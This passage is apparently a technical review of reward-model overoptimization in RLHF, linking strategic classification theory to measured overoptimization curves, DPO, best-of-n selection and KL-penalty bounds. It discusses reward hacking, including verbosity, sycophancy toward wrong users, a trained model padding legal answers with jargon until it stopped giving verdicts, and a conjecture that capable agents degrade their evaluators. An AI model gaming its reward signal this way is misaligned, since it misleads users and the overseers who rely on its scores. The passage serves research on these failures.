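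Miller and colleagues illustrate the causal problem with a company that screens programmers by their open-source contributions. Contributing may make people more skilled, or skilled people may contribute more. Both explanations can fit the same records, but rewarding contributions improves skill only if the first is true.

Miller and colleagues' main theorem shows that this difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose a procedure takes the joint distribution of features and labels, plus a cost function, and returns a classifier that incentivizes improvement whenever one exists. To test which of two linked variables causes the other, we can treat the second as the label and set the costs so that people can change only the first. The procedure returns a classifier if the first causes the second, and reports failure if the second causes the first. Repeating this for every linked pair shows the direction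 of every causal link, which observational data generally can't reveal. The proof assumes that some change to a cause can always raise its effect. They stress that the theorem doesn't make the problem intractable, because causal knowledge can come from elsewhere.

Experiments are one way to tell gaming from real improvement. Shavit and colleagues point out that an evaluator who publishes several rules and observes the results is running an experiment. In their linear setting, testing one rule per visible feature is enough to find the rule with the best outcomes. In RLHF, this would mean optimizing policies against several different scores and having people judge the answers. A simpler experiment is to edit an answer, for example by adding 200 words of filler, and ask people which version is better.

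The theorem also depends on the cost function. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a classifier uses only a symptom of quality, which has no effect on quality itself. The classifier still produces improvement if changing the cause and the symptom together has a lower cost than changing the symptom alone. The KL penalty often has this property. If two features usually rise together in reference responses, raising only one produces rarer responses, and so more divergence, than raising both in their usual proportion.

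### Length and agreement as both gaming and improvement

Suppose an answer's length is the sum of explanation and padding, which are independent standard normal variables among reference responses. The true reward is the explanation minus a quarter of the padding. A developer who fits a reward model to length alone gets a positive slope of 0.375, because longer reference responses are better on average.

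Raising the average length by 2 adds 0.75 to the proxy reward however the policy does it.

| How length rises by 2 | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation +1, padding +1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Padding +2 | 2 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

With a KL penalty, the best response raises explanation and padding equally, as in the first row. The exponential tilt makes long answers more common, but answers with the same score keep their relative frequencies, so long answers contain the same mix of explanation and padding as before. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that people who newly acquire a set of features do as well as those who already had it. This assumption holds exactly for the tilt when the feature is the score itself. It also holds for best-of-n.

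For a given prompt, an exact best response therefore overoptimizes only if the average true reward among reference responses falls somewhere as the score rises. This average falls beyond φ = 4 in the one-feature example but never falls in the length example.

A policy trained without a penalty has no such protection. The changes in both rows of the table earn the same proxy reward, so the outcome depends on which one the training algorithm finds first. If it finds padding first, training breaks the correlation that made length a useful signal, just as families do when they buy books that nobody reads. Shavit and colleagues describe the same failure in ordinary regression, which credits visible features with the effects of hidden causes that are correlated with them.

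Agreeing with the user can also be either gaming or improvement, depending on the prompt. Suppose users state views that are right 80% of the time, and the reference policy agrees with 70% of the right views and 40% of the wrong ones. Its answers are then correct 68% of the time. If the reward model favors agreement so strongly that the policy always agrees, accuracy rises to 80% overall but falls from 60% to zero for users who are wrong. Miller and colleagues also define improvement for individuals, and by that definition the same reward model incentivizes improvement for users who are right and gaming for users who are wrong, though the average gold reward would show only the improvement.

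In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues classify verbosity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as exploiting surface traits that have no causal connection to success. That description fits padding and agreement with false claims, but rewarding length or agreement can also produce real gains.

### When the two sides want the same thing

*Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) replaces the assumption that people want to be accepted with a more general payoff, which can depend on private information. For example, users of a recommendation system want it to predict correctly, which is also its objective.

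Levanon and Rosenfeld call incentives aligned if some classifier is at least as accurate on people's changed features as the best classifier is on their original ones. They tested the idea on data from 290 shoppers and 300 coats. Simulated shoppers adjusted their profiles so that the system's predictions fit their past experiences. With 24 past experiences per shopper, a training method that anticipated these changes was up to 6.4% more accurate than a standard one.

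This kind of alignment differs from improvement because the label stays fixed. A shopper who edits a profile helps the system predict which coats they like, but their taste in coats doesn't change. The policy in RLHF instead gets its payoff from high scores, whether or not they are accurate. The more general payoff is still useful because it can describe an agent that responds partly to an evaluator and partly to something else.

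### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang use a mixed payoff of this kind to argue that reward hacking is a structural result of limited evaluation. They adapt their employer-and-worker model from a 1991 paper by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, with a reward model or other evaluator as the performance measure. They state five axioms:

- Quality has N dimensions, with N at least 2.
- The evaluator covers only K of them, with K less than N.
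- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- Total effort is limited.
- An agent with T tools has at least T quality dimensions, plus some fixed fraction of the number of pairs of tools.

The proofs also assume that each dimension has its own kind of effort, with diminishing returns. They also assume that the agent's weight on a covered dimension is s times the evaluator's weight plus (1 − s) times the true weight, where s is the share of the agent's behavior that the evaluation drives. On an uncovered dimension, the agent's weight is (1 − s) times the true weight.

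Wang and Huang's first proposition is that the agent puts too little effort into uncovered dimensions, so true quality falls short of the best possible. Uncovered dimensions have the lowest ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight, so with a fixed budget they lose effort to the others. This proof is correct when every dimension receives some effort. The conclusion can fail when some dimensions receive none, although Wang and Huang say it is even stronger in that case. Suppose quality in each of two dimensions is ln(1 + effort), the true weights are 10 and 1, the budget is 1, and the evaluator covers only the first dimension. True quality is highest when all the effort goes into the first dimension, which is where the agent puts it.

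The second axiom is also weaker than the proof needs. A reward model that returned the exact true quality would give a single number, which Wang and Huang count as K = 1, yet maximizing that number would cause no distortion. Distortion comes from giving some qualities the wrong weight, and compressing many qualities into one score doesn't by itself do that.

Kleinberg and Raghavan give a counterexample to the assumption of separate efforts. In their example, a teacher never measures learning directly, but with well-chosen weights the student spends the whole effort budget on studying. Wang and Huang accept that such links between dimensions weaken the distortion, but argue that some remains as long as the links are imperfect.

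The baseline is a more serious problem for the comparison with RLHF. When s is zero, the agent pursues the true objective perfectly, so giving the evaluator more influence can only make the agent do worse. A reference policy is far from perfect, which is why developers train it on preferences. The model therefore can't represent the initial rise in gold reward. Like the original strategic classification game, it treats the response to the evaluator only as a loss.

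Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the true weight. They say that among covered dimensions, an index above 1 means too much effort and an index below 1 too little. This can fail, because effort depends on how a dimension's index compares with the others. For example, suppose there are three dimensions, each with a true weight of 1 and quality equal to twice the square root of effort. If the evaluator gives them weights of 1.2, 10 and 0, and s is 0.5, the indices are 1.1, 5.5 and 0.5. The agent then spends 4%, 95% and 1% of its effort on them, when the ideal is a third on each. The first dimension gets too little effort even though its index is above 1.

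They apply the index to sycophancy. They expect it when raters can't easily tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, because the reward model then gives satisfaction too much weight. Their other example, length, fits less well. They describe a developer who values conciseness, but their formal model requires every true weight to be positive, so more of any dimension is always better. It can represent too much effort on thoroughness, but not padding that makes an answer worse.

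If every pair of tools adds a dimension, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluator that covers five dimensions per tool then covers 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools, but only 10% with 100. In their second proposition, Wang and Huang prove that coverage tends to zero whenever evaluation effort grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They conclude that distortion grows too, citing their first proposition, but that proposition shows only that distortion exists. The new dimensions might also matter very little.

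Wang and Huang also claim that better coverage and better internal motivation reinforce each other, but they support this with an intuitive argument rather than a proof. They conjecture that agents above some level of capability will start to degrade the evaluation itself, and that making an agent more capable can then reduce true quality. They leave experimental tests of the whole framework to future work.

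### A measured case of gaming

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to raise a score based on the citations, legal jargon and length of its legal writing. The score did not depend on whether the answer was correct. They used a KL weight of 0.02 and tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions from 16 legal reasoning tasks.

| | Before training | After training |
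|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 107 | 193 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Questions answered in the required format | 90% | 11% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50% | 7% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 56% | 66% |

Almost all of the lost accuracy comes from missing answers. The last row is only weak evidence that the model's legal reasoning survived, because it rests on about 35 answers after training. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54% to 20%, but the model answered only five of them after training.

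The score rewarded length up to about 308 words, but a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) cut responses off well before that. The model learned to fill the available space, and its verdict was supposed to come at the end. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether it learned to avoid committing itself or ran out of room. They argue that giving no verdict is the optimal response to their score. Under their assumptions, it is only one of several optimal responses, because a long answer with a verdict would score just as well. That changes when the length limit applies, because the verdict then takes space from text that would add more to the score.

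How bad the result looks depends on the gold reward. By plain accuracy, the loss is 43 percentage points. Sahoo and Shenk also use a measure that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. By that measure, the figures in the table imply a fall from about 0.10 to 0.03. The fall is small because the original model was guessing little better than chance and unanswered questions carry no penalty.

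Sahoo and Shenk wrote the score by hand, so their experiment shows what optimization does to a proxy that ignores correctness, but not how much of the gain from a learned reward model comes from explanation and how much from padding. To measure that, researchers would have to vary explanation and padding separately and compare the reward model's scores with people's judgments of the same answers.

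### Which version fits RLHF

The agent-outcomes objective of Shavit and colleagues matches RLHF most closely, with a graded score and the KL penalty as the cost. The evaluator's success is then the average gold reward of the optimized policy's answers. A training step is an improvement if it raises both proxy and gold reward, and gaming if it raises only the proxy. Under this objective, a developer has no reason to copy Jury's defensive cutoff of 149 books, which excludes people because of where they started.

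The assumption that the label is fixed still holds when an answer is evidence of something that the answer can't change. For example, an examiner might use a chatbot's test answers to decide whether it knows enough medicine to advise patients. If the chatbot memorizes the answers to those questions, its score rises but the rest of its medical knowledge stays the same.

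## What the theory predicts about overoptimization curves

If a policy is a best responder to its reward model, the theory should predict how the gold reward changes as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The original strategic classification game has fixed labels, so it wrongly implies that the gold reward stays constant. The version that scores answers after optimization does better, although much of its success depends on assumptions about the true reward.

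### The measured curves

Gao and colleagues made the founding measurement using GPT-3 models that they had first trained on written demonstrations. They always labeled the answer with the higher score from their gold reward model as the winner, so the labels contained no noise, and they kept 10% of the labeled pairs for validation. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs.

They then plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is convenient because divergence behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fit the results:

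best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues say the formula probably doesn't hold near zero. They tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which gives a finite slope, but the result extrapolated much worse.

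Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was less demanding. They fitted the formula to the early part of each curve and compared its predictions with the later part.

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards, and β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every reward model size. The size of the policy made little difference to how much it overoptimized.

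More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Four passes through a dataset gave the same gold reward as one, but the gold reward was substantially higher after a single pass through four times as many comparisons.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues also show what best-of-n chose for a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

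| n | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward never falls, because drawing more answers can't lower the highest score. The gold reward rises and falls. The right answer has the highest proxy score at n = 10, but the tornado answer later scores higher. The gold reward model also makes mistakes, such as rating the pothole above the sponge.

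### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

To interpret α and β, Gao and colleagues use a 2018 taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, which divides Goodhart's law into four effects.

- Regressional: the proxy equals the gold reward plus noise, so choosing a high proxy reward partly means choosing lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, the share of the proxy gain that is real equals the gold variance divided by the total variance. Noise with a quarter of the gold reward's variance leaves 80%.
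- Extremal: optimization leads to answers unlike the training data, where the proxy no longer tracks quality. The 800-word answer to a one-line question is an example.
- Causal: a feature goes along with quality but doesn't produce it. Informative answers may tend to be long, yet making an answer longer need not make it informative.
- Adversarial: the policy actively manipulates the proxy.

The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between its slope and α as the regressional effect, and they expect causal effects to look similar. Normally distributed noise can't make the gold reward fall, so they attribute β mostly to extremal effects. They don't expect their data to include adversarial effects and warn that the formulas may not hold for models strong enough to produce them.

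Strategic classification covers more than the adversarial effect, because gaming in the sense of Hardt and colleagues requires no manipulation. Buying books that nobody reads is a causal effect, and the one-feature example overoptimizes through an extremal effect alone.

### Deriving the best-of-n curve

In the one-feature example, the true reward is φ − 0.125φ², and the best response to the fitted line moves the mean of φ from 0 to m. The divergence is m²/2, so m = √2·d. Substituting this into the true gain, m − 0.125m², gives

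true gain = √2·d − 0.25d²

This is the best-of-n formula with α = √2 and β = 0.25. It peaks at d = 2.83, or 8 nats, with a gain of 2, which matches the row for λ = 0.25 in the earlier table. λ and the slope of the fitted line determine how far along the curve the policy goes, but they don't change the curve because they don't appear in the formula.

More generally, a true reward of aφ − bφ² gives α = √2·a and β = 2b. If the true reward is linear, b is zero and the gain keeps rising with d, so a best-responding policy doesn't have to overoptimize. In this example, the downturn comes entirely from curvature in the true reward that the evaluator missed.

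*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point with a proxy that overstates every reward by the same constant. The proxy still ranks responses correctly, so best-of-n can't cause a systematic decline. The paper also cites a case in which a score for a model's explanations rose from 23% to 80% because the explanations imitated the expected vocabulary, even though the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

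For any exact best response, lowering λ raises the true reward as long as the true and proxy rewards have a positive covariance among the answers the policy currently gives. In the one-feature example, this covariance is 1 − 0.25m, which reaches zero at m = 4. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same condition to find the best setting for a softened version of best-of-n.

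The match with the measured curve is weaker evidence for best-response theory than it looks. The theory supplies m = √2·d, but the rest of the match comes from assuming a quadratic true reward, which the theory doesn't require. With a cubic true reward, the theory would predict a cubic curve.

The relation between the proxy reward and d has broader support. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that the proxy gain can't exceed σ√2·d if extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution, where σ measures the spread of rewards under the reference policy. The limit applies to every policy, including one that isn't maximizing anything, so no training algorithm can exceed it. In the one-feature example, σ is 1 and the best response reaches the limit.

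Best-of-n sampling follows nearly the same curve in the example. With 1,000 draws, the true gain is about 2.04, while the formula gives 1.96 at the same divergence. So the example reproduces the shape that Gao and colleagues measured for best-of-n, provided real gold rewards curve in a similar way.

The example also tests their interpretation of the coefficients. Suppose the reward model also rewards a second feature, with half the weight it gives φ. This feature is independent of φ, has the same variance and doesn't affect quality. A fifth of the best response's divergence now goes to changing the irrelevant feature. The coefficient α falls from 1.41 to 1.26, which is 80% of the proxy reward's slope, as the regressional formula predicts. But β also falls, from 0.25 to 0.2, and the peak moves from 8 nats to 10 without changing height.

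Noise therefore affects both coefficients, and β doesn't measure only extremal effects. But removing noise from this example would raise β, whereas Gao and colleagues found a lower β for larger reward models. Noise alone can't explain that result. Their explanation, that larger reward models are more reliable on unfamiliar answers, fits it better.

### Where reinforcement learning departs from the theory

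The policy in the one-feature example exactly solves the penalized reinforcement learning objective, yet it follows the curve measured for best-of-n. A different true reward could produce the logarithmic curve, but best-of-n would then follow nearly the same curve, because both methods move the same single feature. No choice of true reward in this model gives each method its own formula.

The fits also support the choice of a logarithm. Gao and colleagues tried replacing it with a power of d, where a power of 1 would give the parabola. The best fits had small powers, which are close to a logarithm.

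The amount of divergence is also a problem for the theory. An exact best response should need slightly less divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, but reinforcement learning needed far more. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, while the steps of reinforcement learning build on one another. They also note that a policy can change in ways that increase divergence without affecting either reward.

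Suppose that in the one-feature example only a quarter of the divergence goes into φ and the rest has no effect on either reward. The peak then moves from 8 nats to 32, but the curve is still a parabola with a maximum of 2. Wasting a constant fraction of the divergence can therefore explain why reinforcement learning is slower, but not why its curve has a different shape or why it reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n. To turn the parabola into something like the logarithmic curve, the useful fraction would have to shrink as training continues. The theory of best responses doesn't predict this, because it describes the policy at the end of training and not how training gets there.

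The two methods look more alike when we plot the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of d. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two rewards and later peaks at a higher gold reward, but the curves are similar overall. The theory predicts such a similarity because when a method favors answers only according to their scores, the gold reward depends mainly on how far the scores have risen. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

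### Why a KL penalty can act like early stopping

For a given reward model and reference policy, each value of λ has one exact best response. These best responses form a single path away from the reference policy, and a lower λ gives a policy further along it. If every training run stays on this path, the gold reward depends only on the distance traveled, and the penalty only determines where the run ends.

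Training without a fixed penalty can follow the same path if each update is a small best response that treats the current policy as its reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that one such update multiplies each response's probability by exp(r̂/λ), up to a common factor, so k updates multiply it by exp(k·r̂/λ). A single best response with a KL weight of λ/k gives the same multiplier, so stopping earlier has the same effect as a larger penalty. Proximal policy optimization, with its implicit penalty, loosely resembles this procedure.

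If the policy best responds, the theory therefore predicts the early-stopping result that Gao and colleagues found for the gold reward. But the proxy rewards don't fit this explanation. If all runs followed a single path, the proxy reward would also depend only on the divergence, yet runs with a penalty reached higher proxy rewards at the same divergence. The runs must have taken different paths, and the theory doesn't explain why their gold rewards agree. As Gao and colleagues warn, the agreement may be specific to their training settings.

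The experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* conflict more directly with the calculation. They compare resetting the reference policy during training with lowering the KL weight. The two approaches gave equivalent proxy rewards, as the calculation predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper says the calculation can't explain this difference and looks for the cause in the training dynamics.

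Even perfect agreement would not show that the policy behaves strategically, because Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of RLHF predicts the same path.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on preference pairs without first training a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which starts from the formula for the best response and solves it for the reward:

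reward of y = λ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a term shared by all responses to the prompt

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the shared term cancels and the prediction of people's choices depends only on the policy and the reference policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded choices, without sampling new responses from the policy or scoring them.

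Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for overoptimization in DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven KL weights. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 other posts with the dataset's summaries, and the models' win rate was the gold reward.

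Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence increased. Runs with low KL weights often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. Correcting for length changed the curves but didn't remove the overoptimization, so longer summaries alone don't explain it.

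Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form that the one-feature example produces, fit about as well as the logarithmic formula, so we can't distinguish those two with these experiments.

The results are hard to explain under the strategic reading of overoptimization. Formally, a DPO policy is always an exact best response to its implicit reward, because DPO defines the reward that way. But one can define such a reward for almost any policy, so this fact has no predictive value. The implicit reward also changes whenever the policy does, unlike Jury's classifier, which stays fixed during the response.

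Rafailov and colleagues instead attribute overoptimization to a lack of constraints on the policy. Preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, and many policies can fit them equally well. Their smallest example has three responses and two contradictory comparisons, one favoring the first response over the second and the other favoring the reverse. A policy that gives the first two responses half the time each minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third response, which appears in neither comparison.

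They also trained small networks to choose paths through a branching tree, using a single preference between two paths as the training data. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data. In the language model experiments, DPO and SLiC policies whose implicit rewards predicted preferences more accurately didn't reliably write better summaries.

Ordinary reward models have a related weakness, since they also must score responses unlike any in their training data. Errors on unfamiliar responses could explain the curves in both settings, although Rafailov and colleagues caution that the causes may differ. Either way, gold reward can rise and fall even when the policy has no fixed evaluator to exploit.

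### Explanations based on selection

Best-of-n separates selection from strategy even more cleanly, because the developer only chooses among the policy's ordinary answers and never changes the policy. Khalaf and colleagues compare the downturn to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The highest of many proxy scores is also likely to be an overestimate.

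Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible curves for the true reward, which can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The shape depends on how the true reward changes with the proxy reward at the bottom and top of the proxy's range. The familiar rise and fall occurs when higher proxy scores go with better answers among the lowest-scoring responses but worse answers among the highest-scoring ones. In one experiment, they made the proxy perfect except among its top scores, where they reversed its relationship with the true reward. The true reward still eventually fell as n increased.

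*Reward-Model Overoptimization as Strategic Classification* also claims that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This holds when the true reward itself has at most one turning point as the proxy score rises, but not in general. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward under best-of-n is 0.63 at n = 3, 0.27 at n = 25, 0.70 at n = 250 and almost zero at n = 5,000, so the curve has two peaks.

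Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose that the proxy scores of right answers and of wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. Right answers have the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. In a small sample, the higher average usually wins. In a large one, the top score tends to come from the more variable group. The changeover happens at roughly

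n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, accuracy starts to decline toward zero after about 260 draws. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, the decline starts after only about 7. If the standard deviations are equal, accuracy does not decline. Yano and colleagues report that their experiments with synthetic data and real reward-model scores are consistent with the theory.

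These results agree with the condition from the previous section, that an exact best response overoptimizes only if the average true reward falls somewhere as the score rises. In the model of Yano and colleagues, this average falls at very high scores, where nearly all answers are wrong. Selection and best response therefore produce similar curves for the same reason, and you can't tell from a curve's shape which one produced it.

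### How much optimization the data can support

The formulas of Gao and colleagues don't specify how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes a law for this dependence. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the achievable gold gain grows roughly in proportion to √min{log M, K}. Further optimization therefore helps until K reaches log M. After that, only more data can help, and the improvement is slow.

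Their model starts with a pool of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses without any information about the rewards, while the optimized policy can use the M comparisons. They prove that

gold gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof consists of two separate limits. The first comes from the divergence budget. A general inequality for KL divergence shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With K = d², this is the σ√2·d limit from earlier, now applied to the gold reward.

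The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so the policy can expect only an average reward from them. At most, it can find the best of the 2pM relevant responses, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln N) above average.

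Aouad and colleagues also describe a method whose gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound for large budgets. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to get the full ranking. The policy then draws a random subset of the relevant responses, small enough to stay within the divergence budget, and chooses the highest-ranked response in it.

Because of the logarithm, the limit rises slowly with more data. Even if every response were relevant to every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the limit by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

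To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and 95% to 96% when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

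These fits are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. For the smallest proxy, curves based on M and √M explained only 57% and 80% of the variation, but log M without the square root explained 99.0%, compared with 99.2% for the proposed law. With noisy labels, log M did slightly better. Over the range of M tested, √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M, so it is barely possible to distinguish the two with ten trained proxies. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests with noiseless labels favored the square root.

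The law also seems to hold when its assumptions are somewhat violated, since the gold rewards that Aouad and colleagues examined were skewed rather than normal. They have not yet tested it on policies trained by reinforcement learning, where the logarithmic curve and the extra divergence appear. Their second optimization method only reweights samples from the reference policy.

The theory has no strategic agent. The policy selects responses using limited information, and nothing changes in reaction to an evaluator. This is enough to explain why gains first grow with √K and why the data limit them, but it doesn't explain why the gold reward falls. In the proof, the proxy reward of each response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The policy's expected gold and proxy rewards are then always equal, so a larger divergence budget can't lower the expected gold reward.

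Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pM) and warn that increasing it faster risks overoptimization. Their theorem, however, shows only that the additional divergence brings little or no benefit. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy rates some responses more highly than the data justify, as the straight line does beyond φ = 4 in the one-feature example.

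## When a KL penalty keeps the loss bounded

In strategic classification, an applicant stops changing when the next change would cost more than it is worth. Suppose a school replaces its cutoff with a score, and each book a family buys adds 0.05 to its payoff. If every book costs 0.04, families never have a reason to stop buying. If the price instead rises with each purchase, a family stops when the price reaches 0.05. A cost therefore limits how much applicants change only if it eventually grows faster than the reward.

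When a policy gives a response that is unusual under the reference model, most of the KL penalty comes from the response's surprisal, which is its negative log probability under that model. The penalty can therefore limit the damage only if responses become rare quickly enough under the reference model as the reward model's errors on them grow.

### A bound on the expected error

Let e(y) be the proxy reward of a response minus its true reward, so that a positive error means the reward model overrates the response. An optimizer would do the most damage if it maximized this error directly. The closed-form optimum shows how far it could get. With e in place of the proxy reward and 1/t in place of λ, no policy can score higher than (1/t) ln E_ref exp(t·e), where E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses. Moving the penalty to the other side gives, for every policy and every t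 above 0,

expected error ≤ (KL + ln E_ref exp(t·e)) / t

This bound holds however the policy was trained, even if the policy is not a best response. The bound depends on the reward model only through the average of exp(t·e), which is large when the reference policy sometimes gives responses that the reward model badly overrates.

We can shift the error so that it averages zero under the reference policy. The shifted error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if ln E_ref exp(t·e) is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, which roughly means that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With the best choice of t, the bound becomes σ√(2KL), the same limit that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* places on the gold reward. Here the bound limits how much of the proxy gain can be false. If σ is 0.2, a policy 8 nats from the reference has an expected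 error of at most 0.8.

A policy trained with a KL penalty should have a proxy gain of at least λ × KL, because otherwise the reference policy would have scored better on the training objective. The true gain is the proxy gain minus the expected error. Setting t = 1/λ in the general bound makes the KL terms cancel, leaving

true gain ≥ −σ²/(2λ)

The loss against the reference policy is therefore bounded no matter how far the policy moves. With σ at 0.2 and λ at 0.1, the policy can be at most 0.2 points worse than the reference. With λ at 0.0001, the KL weight that Wolf and colleagues used, the limit would be 200 points, which is no protection in practice. The bound also doesn't rule out overoptimization, since a policy can fall far below its peak and still be better than the reference.

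### The one-feature example

In the one-feature example, the reward model's error is 0.125φ², minus a constant that makes its average zero. When the best response moves the mean of φ from 0 to m, the average of φ² rises by m², so the expected error rises by 0.125m². The KL divergence is m²/2, so the expected error rises by 0.25 per nat.

Sub-Gaussian error can't keep growing at this rate, because its upper bound grows only with the square root of the KL divergence. The proxy gain in the example also grows with the square root, as √(2KL), so the example's faster-growing error overtakes it at 32 nats.

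The reason is that φ² has a heavier tail than φ. The probability that the error exceeds x falls roughly as exp(−4x), so the average of exp(t·e) is finite only when t is below 4. The general bound still applies for those values. At 8 nats, with the best choice of t, it shows that the expected error is at most 2.37, while the best response has an error of 2. A policy could reach 2.37 by widening the distribution of φ instead of shifting it, because the reward model overrates very low values of φ as much as very high ones.

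The bound on the loss requires t = 1/λ, so it exists only when λ is above 0.25. At λ = 0.5, it limits the loss to at most 0.05. The true gain peaks at λ = 0.25, and the actual loss grows without bound as λ approaches zero. For any true reward of the form aφ − bφ², the λ above which the bound exists and the λ that maximizes the true gain both equal 2b.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The average of exp(t·e) is then infinite for every positive t, so the entropy bound gives no limit whenever the divergence is above zero.

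Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. No bound based on KL divergence alone can therefore limit the average proxy reward in this case. These policies behave almost exactly like the reference policy but give responses with enormous scores slightly more often.

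For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x of at least 1. The reference policy gives a response with an error above 1,000 once in a billion responses, and such errors average 1,500. A policy that gives these responses 1% of the time raises the average error by about 15.

| Error threshold | Reference probability | New probability | Rise in average error | KL (nats) | Largest change in true reward |
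|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The last column applies the √(2KL) limit to the true reward, assuming it is sub-Gaussian with a scale of 1. The proxy gain can therefore stay near 15 while the true reward hardly changes, however the two are related. If the error were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, raising its average by 15 would take a KL divergence of 150 nats.

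In this example, an error ten times as large adds only 6.9 nats of surprisal, so the KL penalty grows much more slowly than the reward. The training objective has no maximum for any λ, and the closed-form optimum doesn't exist.

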